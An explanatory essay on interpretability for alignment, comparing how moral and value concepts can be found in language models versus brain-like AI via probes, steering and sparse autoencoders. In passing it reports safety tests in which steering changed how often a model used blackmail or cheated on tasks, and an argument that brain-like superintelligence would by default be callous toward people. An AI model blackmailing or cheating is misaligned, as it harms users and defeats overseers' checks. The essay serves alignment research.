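# Whether human value concepts are harder to find inside brain-like AI than inside language models

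## The question, the two kinds of system, and what counts as finding a concept

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Several alignment proposals start with a trained system that someone wants to care about human flourishing, honesty, or the law. The first step is to find where the system represents that concept. This is hard because nobody put the concept there by hand. A trained neural network is a very large collection of unlabeled numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusted until the network did its job well.

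How hard it is to find human value concepts inside an AI system may depend on how the system learned. Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, now deals largely with language models, which learn their concepts from human writing. Some researchers expect the most powerful AI to learn roughly as a brain does, from perception, action and reward, with language as one part of its experience. The question is whether human value concepts would be harder to find in such a system than in a language model and, if so, at which stage of the search.

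### The two kinds of system

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and they are where anyone looking for a concept has to look. Out of the last layer comes a probability for every possible next token. Training then compares this forecast with the token that really came next and adjusts the network to make that token likelier. In symbols, it lowers the average of

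$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the network gave it. Nothing in the formula mentions honesty or flourishing. But a network that has to predict novels, court transcripts and obituaries does better if its activations keep track of who is lying and whose life went well, so training tends to produce activity that tracks such things. Developers usually go on to train the network further, on examples of good answers, on people's ratings, and by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and a score strengthens whatever worked.

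"Brain-like AI" comes from the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, who writes "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), the first post of his series on the subject, uses the term for an AI that can do the intelligent things humans do, for the same underlying reasons, because its code uses similar algorithmic ingredients. Such a system is not a copy of anyone's brain, and it doesn't need simulated neurons, consciousness or a whole body. Byrnes notes that some people who were quadriplegic from birth are highly intelligent, and he expects that some way of acting, such as opening a virtual book at a particular passage, will be enough.

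The existing systems most similar to brain-like AI are certain reinforcement learners. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) classes brain-like AI as a not-yet-invented variation on "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning, in which the system predicts the results of its actions ("model-based"), and one part proposes what to do while another scores it ("actor-critic"). He thinks aligning such a system has somewhat more in common with aligning the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than with aligning language models.

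Three parts of the system matter here. The world model is learned, and it represents how things are and predicts what will happen. Any concept of flourishing the system has will be in the world model. The value function is also learned, and it scores thoughts and plans as good or bad. Byrnes calls this score valence. The reward function is ordinary code that the designers write, rather than something the system learns. On Byrnes's account, its counterpart in people makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

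Suppose the system forms the thought of going to the store. The world model fills in what that would involve, and the value function gives the thought a valence. If the valence is high, the system tends to act on the thought; if it is low, another thought takes its place. Then something happens, the reward function issues a reward, and the value function learns from the surprise. In the textbook version of this rule the surprise is

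$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the value function's score and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that discounts the future. When $\delta$ is positive, things went better than the score predicted, and training raises the score. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk notes that some dopamine neurons respond in close parallel to an error signal of this sort. It also describes a complication. Byrnes thinks the brain learns to predict many innate signals besides overall valence, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, including oncoming goosebumps and tears.

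In *Conclusion*, the fifteenth post of the series, Byrnes writes that he expects both the world model and the value function to start from nothing by default. The system also keeps learning after it is deployed. So the designers control one small piece of code, and everything they would want to point it at is learned later, in a structure without labels.

### Representing a value and caring about it

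A system represents a value when its internal activity tracks that value. It cares about the value, in the thin sense that alignment requires, when it chooses plans because they serve that value. A system can represent a value without caring about it. For example, a con artist needs an excellent concept of honesty, and so does a network that predicts the con artist's next line.

In a brain-like AI, having a concept and caring about it are physically separate, or nearly so. The concept is in the world model, and whether the system cares about it depends on how the value function responds when the concept appears in a plan. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. If someone sets its reward function to return zero every time, the program will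 produce random outputs forever and will not start pursuing justice. Byrnes argues that the same is true of the brain, where prediction alone could build a picture of how things are but could not make anything matter. He bases this on Hume's law, the thesis that no "ought" follows from premises that contain only "is", and grants that not everyone believes it. Even if Hume's law is false, a system could have an excellent model of human welfare and a value function that gives welfare no weight. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to have radically nonhuman motivations unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

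A language model has no such division. Some reinforcement learning methods train a separate value network alongside the model, but users normally run the finished model without it. Any dispositions the model has lie in the same weights that predict the text. Researchers therefore have no second component to inspect, but they also have no obvious place to attach "good" to the concept of flourishing once they have found it. The idea behind one of Byrnes's plans is to edit a value function directly, which requires a system that has one.

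### What counts as finding it

"We found the honesty concept" can mean several things, and people who disagree about which kind of system makes concepts harder to find sometimes mean different things by "finding" one. Five tests distinguish these meanings.

1. There has to be a starting point. The searcher needs a label, meaning a known link between some piece of internal activity and a human word or example. With a language model one can type in sentences about people whose lives go well. With a system that learned from cameras and rewards one may have to stage the situations, or wait for them.
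2. There has to be a readout, a procedure that takes in the system's activity and returns an answer: flourishing present, or absent, or present to such a degree. It has to work on cases that played no part in building it.
3. The readout has to track the intended concept. Flourishing tends to come along with health, money, smiling faces and the approval of whoever rated the examples. A readout of smiles will do well until it meets someone who smiles in misery.
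4. The activity has to have a causal link to behaviour. Networks carry a good deal of information that makes no difference to their output. The check is to intervene, by strengthening or suppressing the activity, and see whether behaviour changes in the way the concept would predict.
5. The finding has to stay true as the system learns. New experience may move the concept, split it, or leave it in place with a changed meaning. Some cases will also be unlike anything the system learned from, and somebody then has to decide what flourishing even amounts to there, a problem that goes by the name of concept extrapolation.

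How many of these someone needs depends on the use. An alarm that warns a human supervisor doesn't need the fourth, because it only has to be accurate. Making the concept into a goal requires all five, and Byrnes's worries are mostly about the last ones on the list. In his review of 2025, he says his plan to plant good desires in an AI clashes with continuous learning, changes in the system's circumstances, and concept extrapolation.

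### Three positions

On one view, text gives language models a large advantage. Human writing mentions almost everything people value, usually by name and in thousands of settings, so a researcher can start with the word and look for the matching concept inside the model. A brain-like learner's world model may not offer any such starting point. This view comes naturally to people who plan alignment around language models. The 2026 post *My research agenda and work*, for example, looks for plans that use those models' strengths, though those strengths include more than labels. However, Byrnes calls the world models of both brain-like AI and language models "unlabeled", and he is right, because a language model's activations don't come with labels. Text does make it easy to produce examples and test guesses. That helps a great deal with the first two tests, but how much it helps with the third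 is less clear.

The opposing view starts from grounding, which ties a concept to perception, action or bodily states rather than only to other words. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how a thinking system connects abstract symbols to the things they stand for. If a concept of pain is tied only to other words, perhaps many different concepts would fit those words. A learner that falls over, watches faces and has to predict what happens next works under more constraints, so fewer candidate concepts should fit. The concept might take more work to find but more often be the right one. Yann LeCun, formerly at Meta, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are the best-known advocates of building AI that models the world or learns from its own experience. Their arguments concern what such systems could do. The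 further claim that these systems' concepts would be easier to identify from outside needs its own evidence, and it is weakest for flourishing, which nobody can see or touch.

Another view is that the difference is small. A brain-like AI at human level would read and hear people talk. Its world model, much like a person's, would contain the word "honest" along with the occasions on which people used it, so a searcher could start from the word, as with a language model. Byrnes's example of the virtual book already assumes a system that reads. His own conclusion is similar. Some people have argued to him that a brain-like AI would be *easier* to interpret than a language model, and he calls the comparison a "red herring" whichever way it comes out. Some of what a system learns may be impossible to describe, like the knack of a charismatic salesperson. The millions of entries to study would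 keep changing, and a developer who paused to study them would fall behind one who didn't. These are good reasons to doubt that interpretability will be enough by itself, but they don't show that the two kinds of system are equally hard to interpret. The comparison still matters to someone who needs to find one concept rather than millions.

### Evidence about a system nobody has built

No human-level brain-like AI exists, so all the evidence about one comes from stand-ins that each have some of the relevant features and lack others. Vision models learn from images, in some cases without any words, but most of them never act or receive rewards. Game players such as MuZero have the right architecture, with a learned model, a value function and a reward, but their games don't involve honesty. Models trained on video from a child's point of view learn from roughly the right kind of experience,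 but very little of it. Real brains have all the relevant features, including the social concepts, but researchers can record from only a small part of a human brain at a time. The people they scan also grew up with language and a human set of innate drives, which a brain-like AI need not have. A result from any of these stand-ins applies to brain-like AI only to the extent that the missing features don't matter.

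### Whether language models will plateau

Byrnes works on a hypothetical system because he thinks it is the one that will matter. He guesses that training in the style of language models will level off before it produces AGI as he defines it, and that brain-like approaches will arrive later. At the end of 2025, he conceded that no plateau had appeared and joked that one was due any day. A new edition of *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), dated December 4, repeats the premise behind his guess, that the brain's main learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. Asked when superintelligent brain-like AI will arrive, he says 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could be more or less.

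Results from language models in the autumn of 2026 make the guess harder to hold. In October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average budget of three hours of computing per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. On a plain reading, these results count against Byrnes's claim in January that language models can't really figure things out beyond the range of what humans have already done.

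He can still make a narrower claim. His test case is to write a business plan, found the company, and grow it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, all without human intervention. Unlike a famous conjecture, a business has no exact statement of the problem and no mechanical check of success. The proofs therefore don't settle whether language models could pass his test, though they do remove one of the more intuitive reasons for expecting them to fail.

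Opinion elsewhere is just as divided. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) found little hard evidence that making models bigger will soon stop improving them. But LeCun says that scaling language models will not by itself reach human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field is back in an "age of research". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimates that the company is 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) contrasts his view with that of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks the whole framing is wrong. *My research agenda and work* takes a middle position, predicting that the first AI capable of taking control will be a language model with continuous learning and executive function added, while allowing that Byrnes's scenario could happen first.

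### Systems in between

That middle course matters for the comparison because a language model that acts and keeps learning is no longer a pure case of either kind. Developers are already moving current models in this direction by training them on images and sound as well as text, connecting them to robots, and putting increasing effort into reinforcement learning. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to the large labs, as saying that more than half of the company's training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

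That figure measures one supplier's workload, not how much of a model's ability, or how many of its concepts, came from reward. Byrnes thinks not much did, and titled a July 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. The reason that most struck one reader of the post was that a model learns something from every token when it imitates text, whereas reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. If that is right, even a language model trained heavily with reinforcement learning may have got its concept of honesty almost entirely from text, and reward may mainly have changed when the model uses it.

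Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the lab aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". If such an agent succeeded in a world full of people, it would presumably learn to read.

An actual system can resemble a language model in some respects and brain-like AI in others, so classifying it as one or the other is too coarse. The share of text in its experience mostly affects how easily a search for a concept can start. What the system perceives and does may affect whether the search finds the intended concept. A separate value function provides a place where the concept can become a goal, and continued learning determines how long any of these findings remain valid.

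## Finding a moral concept in a language model

The search for a moral concept in a language model can begin with writing short texts about it. If the concept is care, meaning concern for the suffering of others, anyone can write fifty such texts in an afternoon. The usual methods all take advantage of this, and the simplest involves nothing harder than taking averages.

### The procedure, in two dimensions

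The researcher collects some texts that involve care and some that don't. The model processes each text while software records the activations at one of its layers, often at the last token, when the model has processed the whole text. These activations represent each text as a list of several thousand numbers, or equivalently as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

The researcher then averages the points in each set and subtracts one average from the other:

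$$v_{\text{raw}} = \bar{h}_{\text{care}} - \bar{h}_{\text{contrast}}, \qquad v = \frac{v_{\text{raw}}}{\lVert v_{\text{raw}} \rVert},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation for a set. Dividing by the length leaves a vector of length 1, which records a direction and nothing else. The usual name for it is a difference-in-means direction. A new text with activations $h$ gets the score $s = v \cdot h$, which measures how far along the direction the text lies.

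For example, in two dimensions, suppose the care texts average (3, 1) and the contrast texts average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and dividing it by its length, 2, gives the direction (1, 0). A new text at (2.5, 4) scores 1 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 2.5. The care average scores 3 and the contrast average scores 1, so the midpoint is 2 and the new text falls on the care side. Its second coordinate is far from both averages, but this doesn't affect the score because the two averages match there.

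This method depends on well-chosen contrast texts. Suppose the second coordinate tracks length and the care texts happen to be longer, so they average (3, 3) while the contrast texts average (1, 1). The direction is then about (0.71, 0.71) and the midpoint is 2.83. A long text with no care in it, at (1, 4), scores 3.54 and is wrongly classified as care.

The last step is steering. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and observes the output. With the original direction (1, 0) and $\alpha = 2$, the average activation for contrast texts moves from (1, 1) to (3, 1), which is the average for care texts. If the model's answers then give more weight to care, the direction has some causal link to behaviour.

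Many studies train a linear probe instead of averaging. The probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels. The weights $w$ serve as the direction, and $b$ sets the threshold. The two methods give related but different directions. In a study described below that ran both on the same sentences, the cosine between the two directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was about 0.7, an angle of roughly 45 degrees.

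### Five moral foundations in fourteen models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. The paper used five of these: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its first version, from January 2026, covered two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The current version covers 14: seven base models, trained only to predict text, and the seven instruct models made by training them further as assistants.

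The texts came from a published set of vignettes, one-sentence scenes that psychologists use with human subjects. One of the care vignettes describes a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. A language model expanded the set to about 200 scenes per foundation, and people checked the results. A further set, used as the contrast, described breaches of mere convention. These scenes match the moral vignettes in form but differ in content. This kind of match is needed for the reason given in the example with the long texts.

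To test whether the directions worked beyond tidy vignettes, Yu and colleagues used them to score Reddit posts that human annotators had already labelled by moral foundation. The posts played no part in building the directions, and the model received only the raw text. They judged the directions by how far apart the scores of labelled posts and comparison posts were, measured as the average distance one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's, in units of their standard deviation.

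In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, labelled posts scored higher on average than comparison posts, by between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations. Overall, the separation was largest for authority and smallest for loyalty. These effects are real but modest. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random labelled post would outscore a random comparison post about 69 percent of the time at the largest gap and about 55 percent at the smallest, compared with 50 percent by chance. Each figure also comes from the layer where the separation was largest, so it slightly overstates the effect. The directions are too weak to judge a single post. But the base models had no moral training, so whatever the directions capture was learned from predicting text.

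Further training changed the structure differently across models. It widened the gap for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 and narrowed the gaps for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also largely corrected a reversal in the Llama models. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical moral post scored below the convention baseline in a third of the layers, so a researcher who picked one of those layers would have read the concept backwards. In the instruct version, the typical moral post scored below the baseline in 4 percent of layers.

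The steering test used a standard questionnaire about the five foundations, with answers on a five-point scale. Yu and colleagues computed the expected rating from the probabilities the model gave to each answer, then repeated this with more or less of the direction added. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating increased almost linearly with the amount added. Steering also affected answers to a questionnaire about general values and a question about political ideology.

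Steering a model too strongly may break it. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which outputs were which agreed that steering between joy and anger moved the tone the intended way. Steering toward joy left the text fluent, but steering toward anger reduced it mostly to garbled profanity. Yu and colleagues checked for this kind of damage with a general-knowledge exam. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by no more than about 1.5 points, so breakage is unlikely to explain their results, at least at the strengths they used. However, higher ratings for care on a questionnaire only show that the model's answers about care have changed, and its conduct may not have.

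### Breaking a direction into features

A single direction in such a large space can mix several things. To take the moral directions apart, Yu and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express an activation as a sum of a few features:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + b.$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ from a learned dictionary, and $f_i(h)$ is how strongly the feature is active. In the two original models, the dictionaries had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active on any one token. For each foundation, the researchers took the ten features whose directions were closest to the moral direction they already had.

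To find out what a feature represented, they ran 50,000 web documents through the model, collected the passages where the feature was most active, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common. Human reviewers then checked the descriptions. In Llama, care was split into separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, among others. This is more useful than a single number, because someone who wants an AI to care about suffering may well want to know which kind.

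Some of the other names fit poorly. One "authority" feature responds to mentions of assistant professors and other assistants, and one "fairness" feature responds to the grading of medical evidence. The sample passage for a "sanctity" feature is about drug metabolism. Evidently a feature can be close to a moral direction without being moral, and Yu and colleagues treat steering as the main evidence. In 17 of 20 cases, steering with the sum of the ten features' directions moved the questionnaire ratings at least as much as steering with the original direction.

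Separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress may reflect how the sparse autoencoder was trained rather than separate parts of the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. With 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both dictionaries. They recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

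One dictionary can describe points scattered over a plane with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), another with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and both will rebuild every point perfectly. Requiring that few features be active at a time is supposed to pick out the right axes, since they should need fewer active features. This works only if the data are sparse along some axes and training finds them.

Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart in a fresh run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Together, however, they covered regions of the space that did recur across runs, though each run divided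 those regions into different features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) traces part of this instability to the quick single pass an autoencoder uses to estimate how active each feature is. Solving for those amounts separately for each activation made dictionaries agree better across runs, in both vision and language models.

A second dictionary might well therefore divide care differently. The steering result depends less on the choice of dictionary, because ten features chosen for their closeness to a given direction should add up to something close to that direction whichever dictionary they come from. So the division of care into kinds of suffering is the less reliable finding, even though autoencoders were used in order to find it.

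### Six directions, and when they form

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined how the moral directions relate to one another. The study added a sixth foundation, liberty, and trained a separate probe for each foundation on pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, syntax and topic. The models came from the OLMo family, whose developer publishes copies saved during training, so researchers can track how a concept forms.

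All six probes reached 100 percent accuracy at their best layer, but each had only 16 test sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 percent. The cosines between the six probes' directions averaged 0.26. They would be close to 1 if the model had one general detector for moral content, and near 0 if it had six unrelated detectors. The same procedure gave an average of 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment. So the foundations are distinct but have something in common that isn't a by-product of the method. What they share may not be moral, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also upsetting, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run a control with emotional but morally neutral sentences.

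This structure appears early in pretraining:

| Training step | Average cosine between the six directions | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

The shared component peaks by step 5,000. After that, the directions slowly diverge while accuracy stays flat. The moral distinctions, at least in this crude form, are among the first things a small language model learns.

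The study then tested dilemmas that pit two moral foundations against each other. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 possible pairings and measured how much of each dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by its two foundations. This share is the squared length of the direction's projection onto the plane, and it ranges from 0 to 1. It was 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes spanned by foundations that had no part in the dilemma, a ratio of 2.7. These figures use each dilemma's best layer, and averaging over all layers lowers the ratio to about 2.3.

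The ratio is solid and held up in a larger model. The other 88 percent is harder to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that it represents the conflict itself, a tension the model leaves unresolved. But the dilemmas were little stories, while the single-foundation sentences were plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson also finds that this difference in style probably explains why the dilemma directions cluster apart from the others. The tension interpretation is a guess until someone tests dilemmas and non-dilemmas written in the same style.

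### The grouping that psychologists predict

Moral foundations theory also predicts that the foundations fall into two clusters, because care and fairness (and liberty, where it appears) protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these clusters. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory places in different clusters.

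The statistical test behind that finding is weak. It ranks every way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three by how well each fits, then checks where the predicted division falls. There are only ten such divisions, so the p-value is 0.10 even when the predicted one ranks first, and no data could have reached the customary 0.05. The lack of significance is therefore uninformative by itself. The ranking is evidence against a strong grouping, because in the smaller model the predicted division never placed better than fourth of ten at any layer, and a strong grouping would surely have put it first at some layer. A faint grouping is still possible.

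Yu and colleagues looked for the same two clusters with a different method, with similar results. They published the distance between each pair of foundations for the two original models, Llama and Qwen. Averaging those distances shows that, in both models, foundations in the same predicted group are farther apart than foundations in different groups. The averages are 1.32 and 1.08 for Llama, and 11.6 and 8.2 for Qwen (the scales aren't comparable between models). Sanctity is closest to care in both models, the same pairing found in the OLMo models.

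Yu and colleagues note that the two clusters aren't stable across human cultures either. They also suspect that assistant training made Llama represent fairness, loyalty and authority similarly, as forms of compliance. That can't be the full explanation, because the OLMo models had no such training. But steering the group-binding foundations did shift the models' political answers in the conservative direction, as expected from the theory. So the theory's grouping may appear in the models' answers but not in the angles between directions.

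The psychological theory's labels were good enough to find each foundation, but the theory poorly described how the foundations are arranged relative to each other. This is a mild problem for someone who wants to locate care.

### How much the direction depends on the texts

The direction found for a concept depends on the examples used to find it. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the six directions from 30 of the psychologists' own vignettes and compared them with the directions from the sentence pairs. The cosine for care was 0.19, and the others ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 0.19 is far more than chance would produce, but the two care directions are still nearly 80 degrees apart. Averaging only five vignettes per foundation gives a noisy result, so directions from a larger set would presumably agree better, though nobody has shown how much better.

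The contrast texts matter just as much. The directions for the six non-moral concepts were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.013, when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences. When all six shared a single pool of neutral statements, the average rose to 0.53, because every direction now included whatever set those statements apart. So the long-text mistake from the worked example also happens in a real network.

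A probe's direction carries over to new kinds of text better than its threshold does. On the dilemma stories, the probes for authority and loyalty did little better than chance as classifiers, yet their directions still ranked the moral text above its neutral partner more than 90 percent of the time. In the worked example, this would mean that care is still to the right but the midpoint is no longer at 2. An alarm that fires at a fixed level would need to be reset for each new kind of text.

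The language of the examples also makes a difference. In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained probes on English and Chinese sentences in a Llama-3.1 model and tested each on the other language. For care, the Chinese-trained probes did 28 percentage points better on English than the English-trained probes did on Chinese. For the positive side of sanctity, the English-trained probes transferred better. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap for care to the breadth of the Confucian idea of benevolence. That is possible, but the sentences were built around words from two different moral dictionaries, and a difference between the dictionaries could produce the same gap. Under either explanation, the concept of care that a researcher finds with English examples may differ from the one found with Chinese examples.

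### Emotions in a commercial model

AI laboratories use the same method on their own models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for emotion concepts. Emotions aren't values, but happiness and desperation are close to what people have in mind when they talk about flourishing.

For each of 171 emotion words, the team had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions, which gave a direction for each emotion. They then removed the components along which activations varied most in unemotional transcripts, so that the directions would be less likely to pick up something irrelevant.

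Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Only the dose changes, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction became more active at the dangerous dose, although nobody in the text is afraid. The model had somehow connected the number with the danger. The overall layout of the directions also resembled human judgments. The main axis among the 171 directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, over the 45 emotions that both lists contained. The researchers give this correlation little weight, since simple word statistics might produce a similar one.

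To test steering, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Adding emotion directions also changed how often the model used blackmail or cheated on tasks in safety tests. This is better evidence that the directions play a causal role than a questionnaire about the same concept would be, because the stories used to find the directions had nothing to do with choosing activities or with blackmail.

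One search failed to find a reliable probe for a speaker's lasting emotional state, including emotions the speaker hides. The team trained a probe on five kinds of invented dialogue. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, it was barely active, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion. It had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. Held-out examples from the same source as the training data are therefore a weak test, and the modest scores on Reddit posts are stronger evidence than the 100 percent score on matched sentences.

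### Moral judgments without human labels

In all these studies, people sorted the texts in advance, but perhaps the model could do this instead. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tried this with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are coherent with one another according to the model. The algorithm doesn't look for a direction inside the network, but it might supply the labels needed to find one.

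The algorithm starts by labelling a few claims at random. It then tries out labels for more claims, and changes old ones, so as to raise the total

$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}),$$

where $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ its label and $p$ the probability the model gives to that label. Contradictory labels incur a penalty. Now and then the algorithm accepts a change for the worse, to avoid getting stuck.

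On about 2,000 everyday moral judgments, the labels matched human ones at least 81 percent of the time in all four base models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested. On a second benchmark, the gains over simply asking the model were large for commonsense morality, where Mistral-7B went from 67 to 96 percent. They were smallest for the questions filed under utilitarianism, where the same model went from 49 to 60 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences across people, but their sample question only asks which of two afternoons with a little brother was more pleasant. The weak result is a concern because comparing how well things went is about as close as these benchmarks come to flourishing.

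The method relies on coherence, so it can only bring out a distinction that is already prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the algorithm, includes a task designed to make it fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm failed because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

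It may also bring out the wrong concept. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods, including a relative of the coherence algorithm that needs less computation, on political statements that varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods produced labels that fitted political leaning better. The methods were also overconfident, assigning about the same confidence to political value judgments as to arithmetic when the two were mixed. The everyday moral claims may have worked so well because right and wrong was the most obvious thing about them, whereas the most obvious thing about a statement on a contested question may be which side it belongs to.

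### What the labels bought

Reblitz-Richardson also ran the experiment that comes closest to removing the labels. A standard clustering program grouped the activations of the moral sentences, using no information about which foundation each sentence belonged to. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the foundations and 0 is chance, the best layer scored 0.03. Comparing this with the near-perfect probes is a little unfair, because a probe only had to tell a care sentence from its neutral twin, while the clustering program had to tell care from loyalty. But Hu and colleagues tested a labelled probe on a harder version of the clustering task, with ten moral categories, and it was 65.6 percent accurate, where guessing would give 10 percent. The activations contain the information, but it is hard to find without labels.

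Researchers can easily specify what to look for in a language model, because every step begins with words whose meaning they already know. People could read the vignettes and throw out the bad ones. The Reddit posts came with judgments from annotators who had understood them. The sparse autoencoder features got their names from English passages, which readers can check to see that some of the names are wrong. Even the coherence algorithm, which used no human labels, worked on English claims followed by the word "true" or "false". Canavan and colleagues trained probes without labels, but they still needed the correct answers afterward to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

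## Finding a concept in a learner whose internal parts carry no labels

A researcher studying a system that learned from cameras, actions and rewards has no set of sentences to sort. Byrnes illustrated this difficulty with a thought experiment in the comments under the post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), which argues that superintelligent brain-like AI would by default be callous toward people.

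Suppose the world model is something like a Bayes net, a network whose nodes represent facts or events and whose links record how strongly one implies another. It has 10 million nodes and a billion links. One entry reads "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209". It means roughly that a certain brand of tire often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but nobody knows this because the nodes are identified only by number. A plan is a list of a few thousand node numbers. Byrnes then asks what procedure would determine whether a given plan will kill 200 million people.

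### What labelling by hand would cost

One could start by having people label the nodes. At one minute per node, labeling 10 million nodes would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours each. Labeling a billion links would take even longer. At one second per link, it would add 278,000 hours, or another 139 working years.

A thousand people could label the nodes in about a month. At $50 an hour, their wages would total about $8 million, which is a small sum for an industry. Language models could do much of the work more cheaply, as GPT-5.1 did when it described features in the study of moral foundations. So I don't think the size of the world model is the strongest part of Byrnes's case.

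A bigger worry is that a minute of labelling may not reveal what a node represents. The labeller sees some situations in which the node was active and guesses what they have in common. That may be enough to identify a node for hubcaps, but a subtler node may make sense only in light of its neighbours, which also need labels. Even when every node in a plan is labelled, the labels may not show what the plan would cause. A plan might contain nodes for a reservoir, a valve and a night shift but none for mass death, because the deaths are a consequence that somebody has to work out.

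A person would also read plans too slowly. Byrnes supposes that a brain-like AI running at human speed would consult its world model about five times a second. Someone reading 3,000 labels at one a second would take 50 minutes to read a thought that took the system a fifth of a second, or 15,000 times as long. Only an automated reader could keep up, and it would have to handle a world model that constantly changes.

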